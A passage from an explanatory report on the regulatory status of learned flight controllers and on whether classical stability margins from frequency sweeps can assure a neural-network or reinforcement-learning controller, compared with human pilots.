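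The remaining requirements concern how developers work. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes a W-shaped development process. Developers set requirements, manage the data, train the model and verify the training. They then implement the model for use in the aircraft, verify the implemented version, and have the data and learning checked independently. The first half of the W is new because ordinary software has no training to verify. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the process depends on a precise definition of the conditions in which the learned component will operate. Without one, nobody can tell whether the data or the tests cover those conditions.

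In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue of its guidance that covers reinforcement learning for the first time. It also covers "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise from a distance or not be present at all. Consultation closed in August. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, a 2025 paper, adapts an existing method for building safety arguments to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision, which is very different from an airliner.

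The FAA, the American regulator, hosted the August 2025 meeting where the SAE and EUROCAE committee presented its draft standard. Such a standard helps applicants most once a regulator recognises it as a way to show compliance, and the FAA can't recognise this one until it is finished.

Neither EASA's paper nor the committee's presentation mentions an approved flight controller trained by reinforcement learning. An authority could approve one under special conditions, particularly for a small drone. But in late 2026 the usual approval process was not available, because even the standard for simpler kinds of learning was still a draft. Research flights like NASA's don't change this, since an experimental aircraft can fly without the approval a passenger aircraft needs.

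### Would margins be enough for a learned controller?

Engineers have good reason to treat a learned controller like any other part of the loop. A sweep measures the real aircraft, so the result doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator. A phase margin of 45 degrees protects against slow computers, slow actuators and errors in the aerodynamic data, even if engineers don't know which will occur. A fixed network is also easier to test than a pilot in one respect, because it usually gives the same output for the same input and every copy behaves like the one engineers tested.

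The comparison with pilots also has weaknesses. The crossover law depends on pilots adapting, which a fixed controller does not do. If a fixed controller had the same response as the pilot with a gain margin of 1.84, and the aircraft then became twice as sensitive to its controls, the loop would become unstable because the controller would not reduce its gain as a pilot would. Some learned policies do adjust to changes, using their recent actions and observations, but a sweep measures their margins only after whatever adjustment they have made during the test.

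Pilots also have similar bodies. McRuer and Krendel found that different laboratories obtained remarkably consistent results, so engineers can learn about one pilot by testing others. Two networks trained on the same reward, with the same average score, may be much less alike than two pilots.

Pilots can also tell engineers that a task is becoming too hard. McRuer and Krendel describe an experiment that measured a pilot's spare capacity directly. The pilot controlled a second, unstable display as well as the main task. The second display became more unstable when the pilot did well on the main task and less unstable when the pilot did badly. The level at which it settled agreed very closely with pilots' own ratings of how hard the main task was. A network with fixed weights does the same amount of computation whether the task is easy or the network is about to fail, so this test would not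 reveal how close it was to its limits.

A more technical objection is that a margin describes a linear loop, and only near the conditions of the test. In the toy loop from the first section (dx/dt = x + u, with u = −2x limited to between −1 and 1), a sweep that keeps x within 0.5 of zero would show a phase margin of 60 degrees. It would also show that the loop stays stable if the gain rises by any amount or falls by less than half (6 dB). These results meet the rule of thumb, but x still grows without limit once it passes 1, because the limit on u has by then cut the controller's effective gain by more than half.

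Several changes can also occur together. The pilot's loop above could tolerate either an 84% increase in gain or an extra 0.15 seconds of delay. But if the gain rose by 40% and the delay by 0.07 seconds, ωcτ would be 6.65 × 0.25 = 1.66, which is above π/2. The loop would then be unstable, even though each change alone is well within its margin.

Conventional controllers have these problems too, as the X-29 simulations with rate limits showed, so the disagreement is mainly about what engineers can assume between their test points. Engineers know where a hand-written controller limits its output and where it switches from one set of gains to another. They can run sweeps on both sides of each change and have good reason to expect smooth behaviour between the changes. A network with hundreds of thousands of weights may change its response anywhere. NASA slides on machine learning list, among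 EASA's early concerns, the lack of any guarantee that a model has no "unintended function". A sweep at one speed, height and amplitude can't rule out such a function at another. To choose where to test, engineers would need other information, such as bounds calculated from the weights or the results of a search for failures.
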